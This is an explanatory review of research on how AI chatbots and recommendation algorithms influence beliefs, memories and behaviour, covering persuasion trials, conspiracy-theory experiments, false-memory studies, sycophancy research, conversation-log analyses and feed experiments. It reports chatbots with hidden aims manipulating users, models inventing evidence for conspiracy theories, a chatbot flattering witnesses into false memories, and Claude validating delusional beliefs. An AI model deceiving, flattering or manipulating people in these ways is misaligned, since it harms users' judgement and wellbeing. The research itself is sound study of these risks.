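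The two studies mostly agree on whether tactics help. Once the model had a hidden aim, giving it a list of tactics did not lead to more harmful choices. The evidence from Sabour and colleagues is fairly weak here, because they divided 233 people among six groups and could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Their comparison is also blurred because, even without the list, the manipulative model knew the participant's personality traits, and its instructions told it to consider the person's vulnerabilities and awarded it points for success. With the list, the model relied mostly on pleasant tactics. It tried to make people feel good in 45.8% of its replies about personal problems and used guilt in 5.1%.

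So the aim of an AI adviser may matter more than its style. This fits the experiment on sponsored books, where the chatbots rarely needed to invent anything. If so, screening chatbots for guilt trips and threats could miss much of the influence people should worry about.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, but only 3.3 points when notices pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation. Exposing the tactics should not help this much if they matter so little, so the notices probably did more than neutralise particular sentences. Someone who keeps seeing warnings about a chatbot will probably conclude that it is not on their side and discount everything it writes, including its honest arguments. The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment, which revealed a commercial interest without criticising the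 chatbot's conduct, had at most a modest effect.

The result partly supports the view that manipulation depends on being hidden, but it doesn't show that people would have noticed the manipulation without help. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, only 13.2% and 28.9% of participants who used the manipulative versions of the chatbot mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although nobody had asked them directly. Most described the chatbot as helpful.

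### Lies and misleading facts

For ordinary political issues, lying does not seem to make an AI more persuasive. In experiments on 707 British issues, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that a model told to make up information was 0.7 points less persuasive than one without that instruction, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Both results make sense if the persuasive models simply made more claims, and made more errors as they ran out of solid material.

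People are poor at noticing such errors. In the later comparison with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the other side had "lied or made things up." Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. The number of accurate claims explained only 75% of the differences in persuasiveness between the 13 groups of persuaders, while the total number of claims explained 89%. If people had been ignoring the false claims, the number of accurate ones should have been the better predictor. Thirteen groups are too few for the gap between those figures to be strong evidence, but the other two findings support the same conclusion.

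Conspiracy theories are different, because fewer good facts support them. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still argued against conspiracy theories almost as well, lowering belief by 11.0 points. But when it argued for them, it raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 for the ordinary version.

Part of that drop came from the model abandoning its task. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to support the theory, it did not, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the ordinary version's. An AI can therefore mislead people quite well without making false statements, by choosing suggestive facts and omitting context. Even without the instruction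 to be truthful, most of the claims that GPT-4o made in support of conspiracy theories were accurate. Fact-checkers could check each sentence of such a conversation and find little to correct.

A drop in the number of claims can't explain this result. Across conversations for and against conspiracy theories, the model made about as many relevant claims under the truth rule (12.0 per conversation) as without it (12.6), yet it became much less persuasive when it argued for a conspiracy theory. A plausible explanation for the difference from the political experiments is that a debatable policy has plenty of true facts on either side, so a persuader gains nothing by inventing more, while only a limited number of true facts support a false theory. If so, lying does little to make an AI more persuasive in general, but it lets the AI persuade people of a wider range of things.

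Even when arguing for conspiracy theories, models that lied more were not reliably more persuasive. In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed several newer models to invent evidence. When arguing for a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 40.7% of the time and raised belief by 23.2 points. Gemini 3 Pro's claims were false 88.6% of the time, and it raised belief by 16.1 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and usually argued against them, so belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that is hard to use to promote conspiracy theories, but the other models' developers had not done so at the time.

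### False memories

An AI can also change what people think they have seen. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery, then asked most of them 25 questions about it, five of which were misleading. One of the misleading questions was whether there was a security camera where the robbers had dropped off the car, although the robbers had come on foot.

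One group answered these questions in an online form, a second in a chat with a scripted program, and a third in a chat with a language-model chatbot that confirmed and embellished whatever they replied. If someone agreed that there was a camera by the car, the chatbot told them they were right, speculated about what the camera had recorded, and added, "Your attention to this detail is commendable." A fourth group, the control, skipped the questioning. All four groups then took a memory test, and again a week later.

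| Questioning | False memories immediately | False memories after a week |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted program | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that confirmed answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details. Chan and colleagues emphasise that the false memories the chatbot induced had not faded after a week, and that people who had talked to it were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was. But by then the control group was also making more mistakes, perhaps because people were forgetting the video and guessing. The chatbot's effect relative to that group therefore fell from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4, or 64% of its original size. Its advantage over the online form fell by about half, from 14.8 points to 7.6.

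The comparison between the chatbot and the scripted program is one of the few clean tests of a deceptive tactic. Both asked the same questions, but only the chatbot added false confirmation and praise. The chatbot produced significantly more false memories at first, with a gap of 9.6 points, and the gap was still 8.4 points a week later. Unlike in the DeepMind experiments, the manipulative tactic increased the effect. Perhaps people rely more on outside confirmation when recalling a detail than when weighing up a policy. Each group had only about 50 people, so the exact size of these gaps is uncertain.

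*Slip through the chat* describes a later experiment in which 180 people read an article and then either read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and chatbots were misleading, and others were honest for comparison. The misleading chatbot caused more false memories than the misleading summary. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, writes that it also made people remember less of the correct information.

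These are false memories of details, which are much easier to create than memories of whole events. In a famous experiment, psychologists persuaded some people that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children, and Chan and colleagues cite a replication in which 35% of participants reported such a memory. But Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* reports that a reanalysis of a 2023 replication found no participants with a fully false memory. Many had described real events or expressed serious doubts. A chatbot that gets a witness to falsely remember a car could still do serious damage in a criminal case.

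### Correction and persistence

False beliefs from an AI are easy to correct if the correction is immediate. In the first conspiracy experiment, an AI argued for a conspiracy theory to some of the participants. Costello and colleagues afterwards told these people that the AI had misled them, and had another AI refute its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, it ended up 3.2 points below its starting level.

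The deception may still have had some effect after the AI corrected it. Among people who had heard only arguments against their theory, belief in it fell by 12.1 points in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second, so they ended up believing it less than people whom the AI had first deceived and then corrected. However, the two groups' conversations were not equivalent, because the correction dealt with specific false claims, while the arguments against the theory addressed the theory itself.

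These were also close to ideal conditions for a correction. It came within minutes, addressed the specific claims each person had heard, and included an admission that the AI had misled them. Someone deceived by a chatbot in ordinary life may never find out, or may find out only after repeating the false claim or acting on it.

No experiment described here has directly compared how long true and false beliefs last after a conversation with an AI. Retention was about 100% after two months for refuting conspiracy theories, and 64% after one week for false memories of a robbery. These figures don't establish that true beliefs last longer, because a belief about who was behind an attack and a memory of a car in a video differ in too many ways besides their truth.

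*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects of manipulative messages persisted for a week among 120 people. Its index of persistence was 0.61 for messages that appealed to authority and 0.32 for neutral messages. It is unclear what the index measures, because the neutral messages had no manipulative effect that could persist.

Much of this gap in the evidence exists because researchers correct deception to protect participants from harm. Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims in the same session, and Akbulut and colleagues and Sabour and colleagues also told participants the truth at the end. These studies therefore can't show how long the effects of the deception would have lasted without correction. Chan and colleagues could wait a week because nothing in participants' lives depended on whether the robbers in a video had come by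 car.

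## What happens when people talk to an AI for weeks?

People who talk to a chatbot for days or weeks can grow more attached to it, and may become more willing to take its advice. There is little evidence that its influence on their opinions or behaviour builds up from one conversation to the next. Most of the chatbots in these trials were designed to please or help people, with no hidden aim, so the results are only indirect evidence about manipulation.

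### A month with a friendlier chatbot

The largest trial of repeated conversations comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot. The friendliest joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and distant. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

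A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works. To create these versions, the researchers found a pattern in those numbers that made replies friendlier when they added it and colder when they subtracted it, and they set the level of friendliness by varying the amount. They chose this method over written instructions because users can often talk a model out of following those. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different style, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the altered model hardly moved. Adding the pattern also made the model more flattering, so the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness and flattery.

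After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because ratings had fallen a little for the friendly versions and risen for the cold ones. People found both about equally helpful throughout.

Meanwhile, people's sadness that their conversations were over grew each week. It averaged 6 points higher with the friendly versions and also rose faster. Kirk and colleagues interpret the results using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. For example, a smoker can crave cigarettes more and more while enjoying them less.

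The difference between the friendly and cold versions is well supported, because the researchers assigned people to versions at random and 91% of those who started were still taking part at the end, with no significant difference in retention between versions. The growth over time is less certain. Most of it came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, so the question about sadness no longer meant quite the same thing. Feeling connected to the chatbot and understood by it, which the researchers also count as signs of attachment, declined over the month, and declined faster with the friendly versions.

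Participants could also spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so after a month were about twice those of a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once. The friendly versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones on average, though the moderately friendly version got the most.

After a month of daily use, people who had talked to a friendly version of an AI were about 6 points more inclined to seek an AI's company in future than people who had used a cold one. Among people who had only one conversation, the version made no significant difference. Repetition may explain this contrast, but so may timing, because the researchers asked the daily users on their last day and the others a month after their only conversation, when its effect may have faded. The trial had no similar follow-up for the daily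 users, so it can't show how long their attachment lasted.

The researchers classed 23% of people, based on their individual trends, as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Because both ratings were noisy, some people would fall into this group by chance, so comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. There was one more case for every 11 people who used a friendly chatbot that discussed personal matters instead of a cold one that discussed politics.

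The friendly versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional health. The estimated difference was zero, with a confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way. This rules out all but very small average effects, but not serious harm to a few people. Participants talked to the chatbot for ten minutes a day under supervision, while the deaths that families have blamed on chatbots involved vulnerable people and long conversations.

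### Loneliness and time with other people

A chatbot that takes the place of friends could become more influential because fewer people are left to contradict it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

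People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, averaging anywhere from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Someone going through a divorce might withdraw from friends and also talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. Across all participants, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly. No group went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

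The versions themselves made little difference. After an adjustment for time spent, emotional dependence was 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale with the expressive voice than with text. But the expressive voice also got people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day instead of 4.4, and the adjustment removes any effect of that extra time.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agreeable chatbot displaces human contact. For three weeks, three groups of Americans discussed personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a fourth group used no AI. The four groups had 1,364 participants in total. About 16% of those assigned to a chatbot did not complete all 12 conversations, and 10% of the fourth group missed a survey.

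People who used the agreeable chatbot spent as much time with others as people who used the neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues think friends seemed less satisfying because the chatbot made people feel nearly as well understood as their friends did. Their statistical analysis supports this, but they did not separately vary how well understood people felt. The comparison is also between two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether using a chatbot at all affects how much time people spend with others.

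### Following an AI's advice

Even a single conversation can affect what people do over the following weeks, by their own account. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal question, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even when another AI model rated the advice as high-stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it.

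The two groups received advice about different things, so the difference of 16 percentage points does not measure persuasion. Many people would probably have done what the chatbot suggested anyway, since someone who asks how to change jobs has usually thought about leaving. The researchers also relied on people's own reports, and some participants may have said they followed the advice because that seemed the expected answer. The advice was mostly sound. The model produced very few harmful replies, and a filter blocked them.

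People who received personal advice felt slightly worse straight after the conversation than those who chatted about hobbies, but the two groups did not differ at the follow-up. A chatbot built for one problem may do better. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that one session reduced distress, with the main measurement after seven days. Its control group only filled in questionnaires, so part of the benefit could come simply from talking about the breakup.

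People may also become readier to take a chatbot's advice the more often they talk to it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. With each session, people reported being a little readier to act on its advice (*d* = 0.08) and feeling closer to it (*d* = 0.19). The analysis excludes the roughly 10% who dropped out. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers can't rule out that people's answers drifted for some other reason.

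The early rise in closeness may not last. In the British trial, feelings of connection fell over four weeks, but participants in the American trial felt slightly more understood by the agreeable and neutral chatbots over three weeks. The trials used different models, topics and questions, and any of these could explain the conflicting results.

None of the trials of repeated conversations above tracked what people did after the chatbot was gone. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) describes a more suitable design, a six-month randomised trial of AI exercise partners that included a three-month follow-up after the support ended. One reason for the follow-up is that, in earlier research, persuasive techniques undermined people's own motivation, so they did less once the prompting stopped. A trial that ended when the prompting did would miss this decline.

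### Flattery and quarrels

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

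The researchers had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with either a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who got the flattering one were about one point more convinced that they had been in the right. They were also half a point, or 10%, less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. Yet they trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. When Cheng and colleagues published the work in *Science* in 2026, it included three experiments with 2,405 participants.

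In these experiments, researchers measured intentions immediately after one exchange and did not check who went on to apologise. It is also unclear how much of the difference between the groups came from flattery. In a version with invented quarrels, the less flattering reply sided with the readers who thought the person was in the wrong, so the difference combines the effects of praise and criticism. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. One conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from criticism making people more willing to apologise.

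### Repeated conversations and beliefs

The most direct test of whether repeated conversations with AI change opinions is a study from Italy, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics with one of four AI models, keeping the same topic and model for four weekly conversations. Of the 2,545 people the researchers invited, 814 completed all four conversations, and the analysis covers 770 of them.

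Most people remained about as convinced of their original position, and those who began highly convinced rarely wavered. But many reported that the conversations had changed their views somewhat, and people who trusted AI more reported more change. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that AI models can persuade only susceptible people.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Every participant talked to an AI, so the study had no control group for measuring persuasion. People who trust AI may also be more inclined to credit it with changing their minds, whether or not it did. The chat window encouraged resistance by offering ready-made replies that challenged the AI, such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?" The study shows that firm opinions can survive four fairly sceptical conversations, but not what a persuasive AI could achieve in the same time.

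One belief did differ after a month of conversation in the British trial. People who had used the friendly versions were 5 points more inclined than users of the cold versions to think AI really is conscious, although most participants still thought it wasn't. The researchers found no significant effect among people who had talked to the chatbot only once, but here too, they asked those people a month after the conversation.

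### What conversation logs show

Researchers cannot ethically try to give people delusions, so evidence about the worst cases has to come from ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones.

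In 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, the classifier found a severe risk that Claude would distort the user's view of reality. Most often, Claude did this by validating what the user already believed. In some conversations, it agreed with users who believed they were prophets or the targets of an elaborate conspiracy. Romantic advice could also go badly when Claude wrote complete messages, sometimes with instructions about when to send them, which users apparently sent unchanged.

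The researchers also looked for signs that the risk had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 720 in the sample, users had apparently adopted or acted on a distorted belief. Some had taken real-world action because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. In another 0.018% of conversations, users had apparently acted against their own values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

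Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to mention it. But classifier errors could also make them too high. When the real rate is around one in 2,000, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 2,000 will produce about as many false cases as real ones. In tests using a four-level scale, the classifier's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. That is good agreement for most purposes, but it doesn't show how accurate the classifier is on such rare cases.

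The logs also can't show what the users would have done without Claude. Typically, the user was seeking confirmation and building on each reply. A person who already believed that the neighbours were spying on them might have confronted the neighbours anyway, or might have calmed down if Claude had disagreed. The analysis also treated each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow anyone from the first doubt to the confrontation, even if they had talked to Claude every day for months.

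### Memory, trust and dependence

Trials that randomly switched a chatbot's memory of its users on or off have found small effects, although many people expect memory to increase a chatbot's influence. In the British trial, people clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but its memory did not affect how engaging they found it or how they felt after a month. In the five-day trial, neither memory nor information from a questionnaire made people feel closer to the chatbot, but the rate at which they revealed personal details grew slightly faster with the version that had memory.

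After the first session of the five-day trial, people with the two personalised versions of the chatbot were less willing to take its advice than people with the ordinary one (*d* = −0.35 and −0.41). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this was reactance to a machine that seemed to know too much. But the version with memory had nothing to remember in the first session, so its different instructions are a likelier cause in that group. In the trial on personal advice, by contrast, giving the chatbot people's details raised the share who said they had followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found a similarly small gain for political persuasion. A chatbot with years of someone's messages might have a larger effect, but nobody has tested that.

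Trust is harder to assess. Cheng and colleagues assigned people at random to a flattering chatbot and showed that flattery increases trust. Confidence tricksters build trust before exploiting it, but no experiment has tested whether a chatbot could do the same by gaining people's trust over several weeks and then giving some of them bad advice. Talking to a chatbot repeatedly could also reduce trust, as Claude's wrong answers seemed to do in the quiz experiment.

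The British trial shows that a company can make people more attached to a chatbot by making it friendlier, but not that attached people are easier to manipulate. In the Claude logs, signs that users had acted on a distorted belief or against their values were more common when they were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. But the attachment may not be the cause, because a person in crisis may be more likely both to cling to a chatbot and to act rashly.

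### Pleasing people without trying to manipulate them

A company manipulates users on purpose if it programs a companion app to make them feel guilty about logging off. None of the trials in this section tested anything like that. A chatbot can also become flattering even if nobody at the company wants it to mislead people. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of individual replies, so if people prefer to hear that they are right, the training rewards the model for agreeing with them.

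There is good evidence that people prefer flattering chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They mostly chose it because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to, and they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Claude's users were also more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions.

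Chatbots have also become friendlier. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was close to the level of friendliness that produced the most attachment in their trial. The researchers suspect this is partly because models are trained on ratings of single conversations, where people like friendly chatbots most.

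Training for better behaviour may not be enough to prevent this. Developers often guide a chatbot's training with a second model that scores its replies. Sharma and colleagues examined a model of this kind, trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. It sometimes gave the higher score to the reply more likely to distort the user's beliefs or make a personal decision for them.

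## Do recommendation algorithms change behaviour lastingly?

A recommendation algorithm is the program that decides which posts or videos appear in someone's feed, and in what order. In experiments, altering people's feeds has changed their political opinions and viewing habits within days or weeks. These effects sometimes seem to last, probably at least partly because the feed itself stays different, for instance when the user now follows different accounts. Most experiments measured people while their feed was altered or just afterwards, so they can't show whether the effects lasted.

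Feeds reach many more people than the chatbots in the experiments above, and people use them for much longer. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users, where a typical user spends about 1.8 hours a day and scrolls through roughly 400 videos.

### How a feed could change what people want

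That platform's algorithm narrows billions of videos to a few million candidates. For each one, it predicts how long the user would watch and whether they would like or share it, and combines the predictions into a score. It sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone, then uses what the user watches or skips to make later predictions.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, explain how such a system could change people's tastes as well as serve them. They represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*, with one number for each feature a video might have, and the video as a matching list, *x*. The user's engagement is the two lists multiplied together item by item and added up:

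engagement = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

A recommendation algorithm that optimises only for the next click treats the user's tastes as fixed and searches for the item they are most likely to click. But if engineers train it to maximise engagement over months, it can also raise total engagement by changing those tastes, since some are easier to satisfy or lead to more viewing.

In a made-up example, a user's taste for cookery videos is 5 out of 10 and their taste for political rants is 4, but watching ten rants would raise the latter to 8. An algorithm that maximises engagement with the next video shows cookery, while one that maximises long-term engagement can show ten rants, lose at most ten points of engagement, and then gain three points over cookery with every further rant.

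Short-sighted algorithms can also shift tastes. If watching something makes people like it more, an algorithm that keeps serving a user's current favourite will strengthen that preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes this as a runaway feedback loop between behaviour and preference. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the far-sighted algorithm drove users' tastes towards a single point, and the short-sighted one did so less strongly. Simulated users who were shown random items kept more varied tastes.

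The simulation assumed that what people see changes what they like, so it can't show that this happens. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

A recommendation algorithm can shift people's preferences without making false statements and without anyone planning to exploit them. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the example of a shop whose algorithm learns to shift customers' preferences to increase sales, at the customers' expense, although nobody at the shop wanted that. Training chatbots on users' approval can create a similar incentive.

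### Steering choices in the laboratory

A trained program can steer people's repeated choices without deceiving them, at least in a simple game. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and a smiley face worth one cent appeared if their choice won. Before each choice, the program decided which squares would win. It was trained to get people to choose one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 wins to each.

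The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. They then trained the program against this network, because training it on real people would have taken too long. The 157 new people who played against the program chose the target square 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of wins.

In simulations, the program assigned wins to the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's wins when the player was unlikely to notice them. A feed has similar power, because users don't know about the videos it doesn't show them.

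The same method worked in a trust game. In each of ten rounds, people could invest money with the program, which received triple the amount and chose how much to repay. A version trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut repayments sharply and paid nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to equalise both sides' earnings, reduced the gap between them.

Later research used a similar approach to alter the explanations an AI gives for its recommendations. This steered people towards particular decisions, often without their noticing anything odd. But Dezfouli and colleagues tested people in short games for very small sums, and did not check whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. The results show that a program can learn to exploit patterns in human choice, but not that it can create new habits.

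### Changing the feed

Researchers ran the best-known field experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in cooperation with the platforms' owner, Meta. One experiment randomly assigned more than 20,000 people on each platform to either keep their algorithmic feed or switch for three months to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. People with the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Three others removed reshared posts, political ads, or some of the content from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of all four experiments as robust null effects on various political attitudes.

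These experiments changed where posts came from or how the feed sorted them. Targeting hostile posts directly had more effect. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, which *Science* published in 2025. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model picked out political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence.

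After three days without any changes, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds. A week later, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale of 0 to 100. People who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals that almost reach zero. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

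Piccardi and colleagues took their last measurement the day after the experiment, so they don't know how long the effect lasted. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad. The final survey found no significant effect on these emotions, which the researchers take as a sign that the emotional effect was short-lived. However, that survey asked how often people had felt these emotions over the past week, while the questions in the feed asked how they felt at that moment.

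Stray and colleagues tested whether such changes work for longer and on other platforms. From September 2024 to February 2025, they changed desktop feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The 9,386 participants either kept their usual feeds or got one of five alternatives, such as a feed that promoted constructive posts or one that added reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. The researchers detected no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

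The effect Stray and colleagues found after several months was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. This gives no sign that the effect builds up over time, but the comparison is rough because the two teams changed the feeds in different ways and measured slightly different things. Stray and colleagues call their results "sustainable" because a platform could keep the new ranking indefinitely. They ran their final survey while the alternative feeds were still in place, so it doesn't show whether any of the change would have lasted after those feeds ended.

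### Turning the algorithm on and off

All the Meta studies started with people who already used an algorithmic feed. If the feed had changed their opinions years earlier, taking it away for three months might not have changed them back. An experiment on X tested both turning the algorithmic feed on and turning it off.

In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report that they paid 4,965 active American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Chance decided which feed each person got. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning the algorithm on for one group and off for the other:

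| Outcome | Effect of turning it on | Effect of turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points (not significant) |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points (not significant) |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points (not significant) |
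| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points (not significant) |

Across all questions on policy and current events, turning the algorithm on moved people's answers 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning it off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, which was not significantly different from zero. The second estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the first effect. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

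Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm also showed people 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer posts from news organisations.

### The accounts people keep

Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference between turning the algorithm on and off by saying that the algorithm introduces people to accounts they then follow. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so those posts keep appearing after the user turns the algorithm off.

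If this is right, the influence can last even if people forget everything the algorithm showed them. Suppose someone tries the algorithmic feed for a summer, follows three activists and then goes back to the chronological feed. A year later they may still hold the activists' opinions, but they will also have spent that year reading the activists' posts. A survey would show a lasting effect but not whether the summer had changed the person or only the feed. If only the feed had changed, the opinions might fade once the person unfollowed the activists. This is one of the routes Frey and Rogers described, in which something outside the person keeps reinforcing a change.

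The best evidence for this comes from a smaller group who let the researchers record both versions of their feeds. Some of them had started with the chronological feed and then spent seven weeks with the algorithm. If they had switched back, conservative accounts would have made up 9 percentage points more of their feed than in the group that had never switched (confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5).

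Nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers inferred what would happen by combining results from two groups. People who turned it on followed more conservative accounts, and people who had already been using it did not change the kinds of accounts they followed when they turned it off. These groups may differ in ways that matter, because choosing the chronological feed takes some effort and people who make that choice may react differently to what an algorithm shows them. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other known differences, but acknowledge they can't rule this out.

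Followed accounts may also explain only part of the effect. The share of people following any conservative account rose by only 3.7 percentage points, less than the shifts in opinion about Trump and Zelensky. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more of them, which would not change this figure. A direct test would be to remove the new accounts from the feeds of randomly chosen people and see whether their opinions changed back.

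Studies of people who left Facebook altogether fit the explanation, because leaving removes the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. But people who leave also stop seeing ads and their friends' posts, and have more free time, and these changes could also explain the result.

### A reminder to go to bed

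A feed can also change without the user following anyone, because the algorithm keeps learning from what people watch. In spring 2022, the Chinese video platform ran a week-long campaign against late-night scrolling. Between 1 and 5 a.m., its algorithm gave extra points to short videos in which celebrities told viewers it was time to sleep. The boost stopped for each user once one of these videos appeared in their feed.

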